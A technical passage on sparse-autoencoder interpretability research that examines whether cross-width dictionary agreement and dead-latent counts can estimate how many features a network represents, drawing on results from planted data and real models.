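The ratio of interference to typical feature strength accounts for much of the difference between these tests. If we measure a feature's strength with a dot product, as in the example in the plane, each of the K active features adds interference in proportion to its cosine with the feature's direction. For random directions, these cosines are typically about 1/√d, so the total interference has a standard deviation of roughly √(K/d) times the strength of a typical feature.

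In Conjecture's data this is 0.14, and an active feature stands out clearly. In Korznikov and colleagues' data it is about 0.45, and dozens of the 3,180 inactive features will look as strong as an active one on a typical input by chance. An SAE's encoder can do somewhat better than this dot product, but it has the same problem.

| Test | Features / dimensions | Active | Interference | Frequencies | Recovery at the best settings |
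|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 50 features | 50 / 100 | 11 | 0 (right angles) | 5% to 34.5% | All |
| Conjecture | 512 / 256 | 5 | 0.14 | Exponential decay | Almost all (L1) |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | 16,384 / 768 | 34 | 0.21 | Long tail | Imperfect, at a quarter of N |
| Plascencia | 256 / 64 | 4–8 | 0.25–0.35 | Two levels | Under 5% (L1) |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | 0.45 | Equal | 99.9% (TopK), almost none (others) |
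| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | 0.45 | Long tail | 43% (TopK), 7–9% (others) |
| *Position* | 16 / 8 | 3 | 0.61 | Equal | 0.97 (TopK), 0.63 (L1), average similarity |

L1 SAEs succeeded when interference was low and failed when it was high, while TopK SAEs worked at high interference as long as all features were equally common. This pattern comes from a few experiments that also differ in other ways. The most direct evidence comes from SynthSAEBench, which varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, raising the interference from 0.15 to 0.36. Explained variance fell for every type of SAE except one that picks its latents one after another. That type's explained variance rose while its feature recovery got worse, so it was using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions.

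TopK is not the best choice for all data. When feature strengths varied more than usual on SynthSAEBench, L1 SAEs matched the planted directions better than any other type tested, though the comparison did not include plain TopK.

Nobody knows where language models belong in this table. If Gemma-2-2b has about 200 active features in its 2,304 dimensions and their directions are close to random, the interference is about 0.29, twice the value in the only one of these tests where L1 SAEs succeeded.

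Differences in how often features occur are a separate obstacle, because an SAE does not distribute its latents evenly among features. *Position* divided 800 features into ten groups, made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, which would give the most common group about 25 times as many as the rarest. So a dictionary can have more latents than it needs for common features while missing most of the rare ones.

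Two results undermine the assumption that agreement between dictionaries peaks when their width m equals the true number of features N. In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, which had 3,200 features, the best SAE of width 3,200 contained fewer than 1,400 of them. In Plascencia's data, doubling the width from N to 2N at a fixed penalty raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%. If dictionaries are still gaining features beyond width N, we have no particular reason to expect their agreement to peak there.

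### What to fix before comparing widths

The first decision is the type of SAE. TopK has the best record on planted data and makes L0 easy to control. BatchTopK, a similar design, failed on the same data where TopK was nearly perfect. A researcher who prefers an L1 penalty should not divide it by width, and should report the resulting L0 at each width. L1 coefficients from other papers are of little use because they depend on how the data and the two terms of the loss were scaled.

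Using the same k at every width is reasonable if k suits a dictionary of width N. It will be too high for the narrower dictionaries, but that does less damage than a k that is too low. A k chosen on a narrow dictionary would be too low at the widths where the peak should be. It is better to test several values of k at a few widths, from narrow to wide, and see whether the best value stops rising.

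The training budget should grow with width. With equal budgets, the widest SAEs would be the least trained, and agreement could fall for that reason alone. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions, they scaled the number of samples in proportion to the SAE's size raised to the power 0.6, as OpenAI researchers had recommended. For width, this rule gives about 1.5 times as many samples for each doubling, or eight times as many for a dictionary 32 times as wide.

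The latents' directions can keep changing after the loss has flattened, so it is better to train until the directions stop changing. In Plascencia's runs, the reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, but the directions kept changing slowly for much longer. *Position* found that for some types of SAE, agreement between runs was still rising after almost 250,000 training steps. Sharkey later suspected that Conjecture's SAEs on real activations had been undertrained. More training does not always help much, though. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates in his best setting, the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

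All widths should also use the same activations, with enough of them for the SAEs to learn rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million inputs appears about 200 times in 200 million samples, and about 15 times in the 15 million that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for their 50 features. The estimate will leave out features too rare for the SAEs to learn, so the dataset size should be reported with it.

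Before training on the real network, a researcher can run the whole series on planted data with a known number of features N. The data should have the same number of dimensions as the real network, a plausible L0 and a long tail of rare features. The SynthSAEBench software generates such data, and training one SAE of width 4,096 on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. If the series does not recover the known N, there is little reason to believe its estimate for a language model.

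## Reading the agreement curve

If the four cases are right, cross-width agreement should rise until the smaller dictionary has N latents. Planted data allow a direct check.

### The heatmap of 2022

Conjecture trained SAEs on its 512 planted features at many combinations of width and L1 coefficient. The researchers then made a heatmap of each SAE's average agreement with all wider dictionaries at the same coefficient. Agreement was high at the settings that had best recovered the planted features, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method works.

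Agreement was also very high for some dictionaries with fewer than 512 latents. The highest value in the heatmap appears to be for a dictionary half the true width, at a coefficient of about 0.18. Estimating the number of features from this peak would give 256 instead of 512.

A factor of two is not a terrible error for a quantity that nobody knows to within an order of magnitude. The bigger problem is that a dictionary with half the necessary latents should have scored clearly lower, according to the theory, and it didn't. If the rise before N can be missing, then a peak could come much too early. (The data also had 256 dimensions, so this one experiment cannot show whether the peak's position depends on the number of features or the number of dimensions.)

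Other researchers repeated the toy experiments in June 2023 and released their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. They published their own heatmap of cross-width agreement beside the original and considered the toy results replicated, though they compared each dictionary with at most two wider ones instead of every wider one. The replication makes a programming error in the original less likely, but it used the same kind of data, so it doesn't resolve how to interpret the heatmap.

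### If small dictionaries learn the most common features first

The most likely explanation for the early peak is that the narrow dictionaries learned the most frequent features and ignored the rest, rather than merging features. Conjecture's data make this likely because the features' frequencies fall off exponentially. If each feature were 1% rarer than the one before, for example, the 256 most frequent would account for 93% of all feature activations. An SAE could represent those 256 cleanly, leave out the others and still reconstruct most of the data. All wider dictionaries would contain the same 256 directions, so the agreement would be nearly perfect.

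This could also explain why the score was slightly lower at the true width. With the same 1% decay, the rarest of the 512 features would be about 170 times rarer than the most common. A 512-wide dictionary has to learn the rare features from far fewer examples, so its latents for them are less accurate and lower the average.

Consider the earlier example with N = 100 features under this assumption. Suppose a dictionary of width m learns exactly the m most frequent features if m is at most 100, and all 100 features plus some dead latents if m is larger. At width 50, every latent has an exact match in every wider dictionary, so the score is 1.0 instead of 0.71. The score is also 1.0 at widths 75 and 100, so the curve no longer has the rise that should have marked N.

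The shape of the curve then depends on whether the average includes dead latents. If it does, the score falls to 0.65 at width 200 and 0.475 at width 400, as before. If it doesn't, the score is 1.0 at every width, so the curve contains no information about N.

Under ordered learning, the agreement curve turns at N only because dead latents appear there, so an estimate from the curve would go wrong whenever a count of dead latents does. This undermines one reason for having several methods. Conjecture hoped to cross-check them, so that if some property of real data misled one, the others might still give the right answer.

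### Scoring in the other direction

The usual score measures whether the narrow dictionary's latents have matches in the wide one. Under ordered learning they always do, so it is more informative to check whether the wide dictionary's live latents have matches in the narrow one. Any feature that the narrow dictionary has missed will then lower the score.

Take a dictionary of width m and another of width 2m, and suppose again that a latent without a true match has a best cosine of 0.3. At m = 50, the wider dictionary has 100 live latents, of which 50 match exactly and 50 don't:

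(50 × 1 + 50 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.65

At m = 75, the wider dictionary has 150 latents but only 100 are alive. The narrower one contains 75 of those features, for a score of

(75 × 1 + 25 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.825

At m = 100 all the live latents match, and the score is 1.0, where it stays for larger widths. The curve again shows a rise that ends at m = N.

The reverse score also rises if small dictionaries merge features, as in the original version of the example. The table compares the two assumptions and excludes dead latents from all averages. At width 75, the merging dictionary has 50 pure latents and 25 latents that each merge two features.

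| Width m | Narrow into wide, merging | Narrow into wide, most common first | Wide into narrow, merging | Wide into narrow, most common first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under ordered learning the reverse score has a simple form. Let s be the best cosine of an unmatched latent. For m below N/2, exactly half of the wider dictionary's latents have a match, so the score is (1 + s)/2 whatever the width. Between N/2 and N it is

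s + (1 − s) × m/N

One measurement in this range is enough to solve for N. With s = 0.3, a score of 0.825 at m = 75 gives N = 0.7 × 75 / 0.525 = 100. A researcher could estimate s from random dictionaries of the same sizes.

The flat stretch below N/2 is also useful because it can at least show that a series has not reached N yet. The usual score without dead latents can't show this, since it is 1.0 both when every width is far too small and when every width is large enough. The reverse score is 0.65 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

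This derivation is idealised, and there appears to be no published test of it, even on planted data. It could fail in several ways. If a wide dictionary has live latents for frequent combinations of features, those latents may have no exact match in the narrower dictionary, and the score will level off below 1 or start to fall. Duplicate latents inflate the score, because both copies of a common feature have a match. If some features are too rare for any dictionary in the series to learn, the score will reach 1 at the number of learnable features, which is smaller than N. A first test would take little extra compute, because it needs only one series of SAEs on planted data, which researchers would train anyway to check the usual score.

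### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues build their theory of ordered learning on their uniqueness theorem from the first section, which applies when at most K features are active at once. Under that theorem, a dictionary with fewer than N directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them.

Two of that theorem's conditions have a more exact form. The feature directions are distinct enough if, for every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries, the matrix F satisfies

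‖Fv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. If two different sets of K feature strengths produced the same activation, their difference would be a vector v with Fv = 0, which the condition rules out. So the activation determines the strengths. The inputs cover the combinations of K features thoroughly enough if, for each combination, the strengths that occur do not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional slices of the space of possible strengths.

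The proof links each feature to the directions that a rival dictionary uses to rebuild it. Peng and colleagues then use Hall's marriage theorem, a result about pairing the members of two groups, to show that each feature can be paired with a different direction if the rival dictionary always uses fewer than 2K directions. The rival dictionary must therefore contain at least N directions.

An SAE with fewer than N latents that keeps to K active ones has to make errors, and Theorem 2, the recovery principle, concerns what such an SAE learns. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active on an input, and number the features from most to least frequent. Define the tail mass beyond m as

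T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_N

Now take any dictionary of width m whose mean squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest that a dictionary of that width and sparsity could achieve. For any required accuracy below 1, there is a constant C such that the dictionary recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

A feature counts as recovered here if some latent's direction has a cosine with it above the required value and some latent is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature. C depends on the accuracy but not on m or N. As m grows, the tail shrinks and more features meet the condition, starting with the most frequent.

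The theorem also assumes that every input has exactly K active features. When one feature is active, every other feature must have at least some fixed probability of being inactive, so no two features always occur together. The strengths must lie between 0 and 1, with no part of that range much more or less likely than any other. The SAE's sparsity must also equal K.

A corollary applies this to dictionaries of different widths. Every feature that satisfies a similar condition at width m appears in that dictionary and in all larger ones. The narrow dictionary therefore has at least as many latents with matches in every wider dictionary as there are such features. This pattern removes the rise from the agreement curve.

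The guarantee is much weaker than in the idealised example, where all m latents were features. If frequencies fall as 1/i² and N is much larger than m, the tail mass is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed features grows only as √m. Quadrupling the width only doubles that number, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks as the dictionary grows. If frequencies fall as 1/i or more slowly, the theorem gives no useful guarantee of this kind.

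The theory also helps little when m is N or more. At m = N the lowest possible error is zero, so an SAE whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest must reconstruct the data perfectly, which no trained SAE does. The theorem also considers only dictionaries whose directions satisfy the inequality above. A dictionary with two copies of one feature violates it, since one copy minus the other is zero. So does a dictionary that contains f₁, f₂ and a latent along f₁ + f₂ (when K is at least 2). An SAE might use its surplus latents to learn such duplicates and combinations, so the theory's assumptions exclude much of what could go wrong on the right side of the curve.

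### How strict the order is

Peng and colleagues also ran simulations, which come closer than any other published experiment to testing the left side of the curve. Their simulated data had 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active on each input and frequencies that followed a power law. They trained TopK SAEs with the correct k = 8 at widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, on about a billion examples each. For every dictionary except the widest, they counted the latents that had a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary. One of their two criteria for a match was a correlation of at least 0.8 between the two latents' activations.

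With a power-law exponent of 1.6, between 93.6% and 96.1% of latents passed this test at every width. Agreement was about as high at a thirty-second of the true width as at half of it, so nobody could have guessed from these numbers that N was 4,096. This result is the best evidence for the objection to Conjecture's method. The data were fairly easy, though, with interference of 0.125 by the formula from the previous section, slightly less than in Conjecture's data.

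A second simulation gave a different result. Its 3,072 features formed 1,024 families, each with one parent and two children, and a child could occur only with its parent. When Peng and colleagues compared activations, 92% to 99% of latents persisted. But when they compared directions, requiring a cosine of at least 0.8, the share rose from 61.5% at width 128 to 91.8% at width 2,048. MMCS also compares directions, so a rise like the one Conjecture predicted can still occur when features come in families. In this simulation, though, most of the possible rise had happened by width 2,048, two thirds of the true width.

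The widest dictionary in each simulation had exactly N latents, so neither simulation compared a dictionary of width N with a wider one. The simulations therefore show the curve before the expected turning point, but not whether it turns.

When Peng and colleagues made the SAEs much too sparse, matches between activations worsened more than matches between directions. Two latents can point in the same direction but activate on different inputs, and MMCS would not detect this difference.

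In other planted data, the order by frequency is looser. In the experiment from *Position* with ten groups of 80 features, features in the most common group were twice as frequent as those in the next. Strict ordering would give all 80 of the SAE's latents to the most common group, but the paper's fitted rule gives that group only about 38 and spreads the rest over less common groups. Each input combined features from a single group, which may have led the SAE to cover more groups.

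Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on 50 features. These SAEs also fall between the two assumptions, because even their cleanest latents contained traces of the missing features. Small traces barely affect agreement. If a latent contains other features at a fifth of the main feature's strength, its cosine with the pure direction is still 0.98. The rise towards N would then be only 0.02, so noise could easily hide it.

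SynthSAEBench lists its features from most to least frequent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) assumed ordered learning, with SAEs of 4,096 latents learning roughly the first 4,096 features, and used tasks based only on the other 12,288 as negative controls. This assumption is reasonable for testing benchmarks, but it is not independent evidence about what the SAEs learn.

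### Agreement between dictionaries of equal width

*Position* suggests choosing k by measuring how well dictionaries of the same width agree. This agreement might also reveal N. The paper measures it with PW-MCC (pairwise mean correlation coefficient), the average absolute cosine between the latents of two dictionaries under the best one-to-one matching. A second score, GT-MCC, matches a dictionary's latents with the planted features instead. Only PW-MCC can be computed for a real network, so the paper proposes it as a stand-in for GT-MCC.

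It supports this with a uniqueness theorem. If two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents, their dictionaries assign different activations to different k-sparse vectors, and the data include a certain set of inputs, then the dictionaries must contain the same directions. For the small test with 16 features and three active, that set has 940,800 inputs. The experiment used only 50,000 and still succeeded, with agreement between runs settling close to the recovery score. This shows that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem doesn't help much to predict when agreement will fail.

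The results at three ratios of width to features look promising:

| Latents | Planted features | Recovery (GT-MCC) | Same-width agreement (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Agreement is highest when the dictionary width matches the number of features, N, and lower on both sides. But the comparison uses three datasets with different numbers of features, and the matched case also had fewer active features. Showing that the peak is at N would require holding the data fixed and varying only the width.

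The two scores in the last row are hard to compare because they average over different numbers of latents. Recovery averages over the best 80 pairs and ignores the 80 surplus latents, while agreement averages over all 160. If 80 pairs matched perfectly across runs, an average cosine of 0.54 for the other 80 would give an agreement score of 0.77. *Position* attributes the gap to ambiguity, since with spare latents several directions can match one feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones. The surplus latents could also be poor matches that lower the average, as dead latents do in cross-width agreement. A histogram of the paired cosines would help distinguish these explanations.

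A more serious weakness of the first row is that all 800 features were equally frequent. Training an SAE with 80 latents therefore didn't favor any one set of 80 features, and different runs could learn different sets. If some features are more common than others, training favors those features in every run. *Position* shows this with another dataset, which had far more planted features than the SAE had latents, and a long tail of rare ones. The more often a pair of matched latents was active, the more similar their directions were across runs. High agreement on common features can therefore occur at any width, even one that is far too small.

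In the width experiments, PW-MCC never exceeded GT-MCC by much and was sometimes well below it. A low PW-MCC is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has missed the features, since PW-MCC was 0.77 in a case where recovery was 0.95.

### Stability in clustering and factor analysis

Statisticians used similar methods long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *Metagenes and Molecular Pattern Discovery Using Matrix Factorization* (2004), Brunet and colleagues grouped tissue samples by gene activity. They approximated the data by a small number k of nonnegative factors and assigned each sample to its strongest factor. For each k, they repeated this from many random starting points and recorded how often each pair of samples ended up in the same group. If the grouping is stable, these fractions are all close to 0 or 1. Brunet and colleagues summarised the stability in a single coefficient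 and proposed choosing k where the coefficient begins to fall.

On leukaemia samples, two factors separated the two main types of the disease, and three factors also split one type into its subtypes. Both groupings were stable and matched different levels of a hierarchy, so it would be odd to call only two or only three the true number of groups.

Wu and colleagues (2016) came even closer to comparing dictionaries in *Stability-driven Nonnegative Matrix Factorization to Interpret Spatial Gene Expression and Build Local Gene Networks*. They compared the factors themselves between runs with the same k. For each factor in one run they found the most strongly correlated factor in the other, did the same in the opposite direction, and averaged all these correlations. This average is essentially a two-way MMCS with correlations in place of cosines, and they subtracted it from 1 to measure instability.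 They chose the k with the lowest instability, which gave 21 patterns for images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) criticised the general approach in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They studied methods that choose the grouping that minimises an objective function. They found that, as the amount of data grows, such a method gives the same grouping every time if the objective has a single best solution, whether or not the number of groups is right. The method is unstable if several different groupings tie for best.

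A simple example is three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, which we force into two groups. The method must merge two of the clusters, and all three possible merges fit the data equally well, so the result varies from sample to sample. This instability correctly indicates that two is the wrong number. But if we move two of the clusters slightly closer together, merging them becomes the single best solution. With enough data, the method will find it every time, and two groups will look perfectly stable. Dividing points spread evenly along a line into two halves is also stable, though the points form no clusters.

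The same reasoning explains the results for undersized dictionaries. With 800 equally frequent features and 80 latents, an enormous number of dictionaries are equally good, so the runs disagree. Unequal frequencies break the ties, as moving the corners does, and the runs agree even though the width is wrong. Agreement can therefore reveal that a dictionary is too small only if several dictionaries of that size fit the data equally well. This is unlikely for text, where some properties are vastly more common than others.

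The theorem applies to methods that find the best solution, but SAE training can get stuck in a worse one. Getting stuck causes some of the disagreement between SAEs and could make agreement low even at the right width.

### Whether sets of active latents add up

Another kind of signal comes from which latents are active, rather than from their directions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether an SAE's response to two features together is the sum of its responses to each alone. The paper measured this at many widths on planted data, though it did not propose it as a way to find N.

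The experiment used two planted features and gave the SAE three inputs: the first feature alone, the second alone, and both together. If S₁, S₂ and S₁₂ are the sets of active latents for these inputs, then S₁₂ should be the union of S₁ and S₂. The overlap is the number of latents in both S₁₂ and the union, divided by the number in either. A value of 1 means that combining the features neither silenced a latent nor activated a new one.

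In the largest experiment, they planted 500, 1,000 or 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and trained L1 SAEs with between 50 and 10,000 latents. The overlap was poor when the SAE had far too few latents and improved sharply as the width grew. With 500 and 1,000 features, this improvement came roughly where the width reached the number of features. With 5,000, some SAEs with fewer latents than features had a reliably high overlap.

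The exception matters more than the two successes because only that dataset required superposition. The other two had 500 and 1,000 features, which can all be at right angles to each other in 1,000 dimensions. The signal came too early on the third dataset, and that dataset was also far from sparse. Each feature was active on a fifth of the inputs, so about 1,000 features were active at a time. The test is worth repeating with many features and only a few active at a time.

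In smaller experiments with 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, the overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1 even for narrow SAEs, so it could not rise much at N. When Bolik and colleagues took the planted directions from an SAE trained on a small Gemma model, the overlap was sometimes high at very small widths, fell to its lowest around 200 latents and then rose again. They warn that a very narrow SAE may respond to many inputs with the same few latents. In the extreme case, the SAE has a single latent that is active on every input, so S₁, S₂ and S₁₂ are identical and the overlap is 1.

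The test is also hard to apply in practice. TopK SAEs cannot pass it because their number of active latents is fixed, so they must switch some off to switch others on. In a real network, nobody can produce an activation that contains exactly one feature, so Bolik and colleagues used phrases. They compared a noun alone with the same noun after one or more adjectives, and found that adding adjectives switched off latents that had been active for the noun. With such inputs, it is hard to tell whether the SAE has the wrong width or the network represents a yellow shovel as something other than yellow plus shovel.

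## Counting dead latents as a second estimate

If narrow dictionaries learn the most common features first, dead latents are the only sign of N in the usual agreement curve. Counting them directly is simpler and doesn't require comparing dictionaries.

### Why surplus latents should die

The number of live latents is the width m minus the number of dead ones. In theory, this count equals m as long as m is at most N, and stays at N for all larger widths. A single wide SAE would then be enough for an estimate, though checking that the count has levelled off requires SAEs of several widths.

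Conjecture expected that if an SAE started to learn duplicates of a feature, the most accurate copy would cause the others to die out. Suppose one latent points exactly along f₁ and another is 20° off. For each unit of L1 penalty, the first contributes 1 along f₁, while the second contributes only 0.94 and also adds 0.34 in a wrong direction, which increases the error. Training therefore shifts activation from the second latent to the first until the second is dead.

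This doesn't work for exact copies. Two latents along f₁ with activations of 0.5 each have the same total penalty as one latent with an activation of 1, so both can survive indefinitely. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and a copy increases the loss only if it takes one of the k places from a latent that would have improved the reconstruction. A surplus latent can also lower the loss by representing a frequent combination such as f₁ + f₂, or a narrower version of a feature. Even perfect training could therefore leave more than N latents alive.

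### The result on planted data

In Conjecture's planted data, latents almost never died in dictionaries with at most as many latents as features. They began to die when either the width or the L1 coefficient α became too large. The researchers then looked for the largest dictionary with the strongest penalty that had no dead latents. It had a width of N and lay in the region where SAEs had recovered the features best. (Their run on a small language model, by contrast, had no dead latents.)

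A dead latent can therefore mean that either m or α is too large. Lowering α doesn't settle which, because a weak penalty may also keep surplus latents alive. Conjecture could find the right corner of its grid because it already knew where that corner was. Choosing the largest dictionary without dead latents is also fragile, since a few latents dying by accident would rule out a dictionary of the right width. It is safer to look for the point where the number of live latents levels off as m grows.

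### How long to wait before calling a latent dead

The effect of the number of inputs checked is easy to calculate. If a latent is active with probability p on each input, and the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing it active at least once in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for four windows. The first is Plascencia's, the next two come from a study of dead latents discussed below, and teams working with large language models often use the last.

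| Latent is active once in | 65,536 inputs | 100,000 inputs | 256,000 inputs | 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 inputs | 48% | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 million inputs | 6% | 10% | 23% | 100% |
| 10 million inputs | 0.7% | 1% | 3% | 63% |

When many features are rare, the live count can depend heavily on how many inputs the window covers. Suppose an SAE has learned every feature perfectly, and the features' frequencies follow the power law with exponent 1.6 that Peng and colleagues used in a simulation. The number of features that appear at least once in n inputs then grows roughly as n^(1/1.6), as long as many features remain unseen. Checking 10 million inputs instead of 100,000 would raise the live count about 18-fold, with no change in the SAE.

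We can guard against this by lengthening the window until the count stops changing. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that dead-latent rates levelled off at around 100,000 inputs for networks that process language, images, proteins and genomes. Their standard SAE had 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, so the average latent was active once in 128 inputs. An SAE with a million latents and 50 active at a time needs a longer window, because its average latent is active once in 20,000 inputs and many will be active far less often.

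### What auxiliary losses do to the count

Researchers who trained large SAEs soon found that many of the latents were dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 90% dead latents when no countermeasures were taken. It also cites an SAE that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Taken at face value, the surplus-latent argument implies that the layer this SAE was trained on has about 12 million features.

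Gao and colleagues made two changes that reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE they trained on GPT-4, leaving about 14.9 million alive. First, they initialized the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to inputs that its own direction can help reconstruct. Second, they added an auxiliary loss that trains a fixed number of dead latents at each step to predict the error left after the normal reconstruction. This gives dead latents a gradient, which they would otherwise not get. Older remedies work on the same principle, for example by periodically resetting dead latents to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

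These methods are reasonable if the aim is a good dictionary, but they undermine the estimate. The surplus-latent argument only works if unneeded latents stay dead, and the auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reduce any remaining error. That error can fall to zero in noiseless planted data once the SAE has found all the features, but it doesn't in real networks. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error at different widths and got a much better fit when they allowed for some error that no width would remove. They suggest that part of this error could be unstructured noise. A revived latent that fits noise is counted as alive even though it doesn't represent a feature.

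Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every direction, without finding any structure. The number of live latents could therefore keep growing with width forever. Switching off the auxiliary loss would not reliably solve this, because latents also die for reasons unrelated to the number of features.

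### Activations with a large average

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on different networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The researchers traced most of the difference to the average activation vector. In some networks, a few of the d numbers in each activation vector are large and nearly constant across inputs.

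Suppose the first number in every activation vector is about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose initial encoder weight for the first number is +0.01 gets about +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The other numbers rarely add up to enough to cancel this, so even before training begins, the first latent is active on almost every input and the second on almost none.

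Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation vector and σ lists the standard deviation of each of its d numbers. For a TopK SAE with a large γ, the share of latents that are dead at the start is approximately

Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. C depends on the number of inputs checked and is about 4.26 for 100,000. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15. With k = 64 and m = 8,192, the formula gives 98% dead latents, which matches the measured value. For ESM3, a protein model with a γ of about 8 in the layer studied most, the formula gives 97%, but the measured value was 83%. The formula can overestimate deaths because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and an extreme input can activate a latent that would otherwise be dead. Across 454 combinations of network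 and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.89 for TopK.

This formula does not include the number of features, but it can still produce a plateau. With γ = 15 and k = 64, it gives about 135 live latents at width 8,192, 143 at 16,384 and 152 at 32,768. This curve reflects only k and the average activation, but a researcher who saw it might conclude that the network has about 150 features.

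Training revives some of these latents, though often too slowly. A latent whose input is negative everywhere can recover only if the SAE learns to subtract the average, and for large γ this takes millions of updates. The auxiliary loss doesn't help because it also applies a ReLU, which gives these latents no gradient.

Simon and colleagues also ran a test on planted data that contradicts the surplus-latent argument. They planted 100 features in 50 dimensions, with five active at a time, and by default used SAEs with exactly 100 latents. No latent was surplus, so by that argument none should have died. But when they added a constant offset with γ of 30 or more to the data, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million updates, leaving 10 to 25 live latents for 100 features. In a run with γ = 40, subtracting the average beforehand prevented almost all the deaths. It also raised the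 mean similarity to the planted features from 0.38, about what random directions would score, to 0.97.

Conjecture's planted data would have had a γ well below 1, because the features pointed in random directions and each was usually inactive. The success of the dead-latent count in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that it would work on networks with a large average activation.

Subtracting the average is easy, and anyone counting dead latents should do it. But for Evo1, a genome model in which four of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, subtracting the average still left about 58% of the latents dead at the end of training. Rescaling the data so that all directions had equal variance reduced this to zero.

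### Activations that occupy few directions

A milder version of the same problem affects ordinary language models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the effective rank of activations from different parts of several models. Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use. It is 1 if they vary in only one direction and d, the number of dimensions, if they vary equally in all of them. It was about 60% of d for attention outputs, which are what a layer adds after combining information from different positions in the text. It was about 90% of d for the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add.

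SAEs trained on attention outputs also had many more dead latents. A plausible reason is that latents start out in random directions, and those that point mostly in directions where the data hardly vary respond too weakly to be selected. Wang and colleagues say they have not established the cause, and their results include an exception. The 4,096-dimensional residual stream of the language model Llama-3.1-8B has nearly the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, but SAEs with an L0 of 32 had 27% to 61% dead latents at layer 15 and at most 1.4% at layer 23.

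Their results for three widths allow us to compute the live counts that the estimate needs. For layer 7 of Llama, these are:

| Width | Attention, L0 = 32 | Attention, L0 = 64 | Attention, L0 = 128 | Residual, L0 = 32 | Residual, L0 = 64 | Residual, L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2,490 | 5,412 | 8,217 | 16,120 | 16,381 | 16,384 |
| 32,768 | 3,175 | 7,979 | 14,103 | 30,576 | 32,748 | 32,768 |
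| 65,536 | 3,919 | 11,167 | 23,049 | 54,329 | 65,438 | 65,523 |

The number of live latents doesn't level off in any of these columns. If it were approaching a ceiling, each doubling of the width should add fewer live latents than the last. At an L0 of 32, the first doubling adds 685 for attention and the second adds 744. For the residual stream, the additions are 14,456 and 23,753. So even the widest attention SAE hasn't passed N, at least not in the sense the theory requires. Someone who trained only that SAE might conclude that it had passed N by a wide margin, because 94% of its latents are dead.

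The choice of L0 affects the live count even more than the width does. At width 65,536, raising L0 from 32 to 128 increases the live count for attention almost sixfold, while quadrupling the width at an L0 of 32 increases it by only 57%. The right L0 for a real network is uncertain, so the live count is uncertain too.

Starting the latents in better directions also changes the count. Wang and colleagues restricted the initial directions to the 768 dimensions in which the data vary most, and compared the result with a plain TopK SAE and one with an auxiliary loss. For the same attention layer at width 32,768 and an L0 of 50, the plain SAE had 6,932 live latents, their method had 27,460, and the auxiliary loss had 32,670. Yet their method had the lowest reconstruction error, so at least some of the latents that the auxiliary loss revived did little for reconstruction.

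Many of the latents that died in the plain SAE could still have been useful. In a blind rating of 50 layer-15 latents from each SAE, 30 from the plain SAE and 31 from the SAE with better starting directions had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The second SAE had many more live latents, and they were of about the same quality, so the dead latents in the plain SAE were not a sign that it had run out of things to represent.

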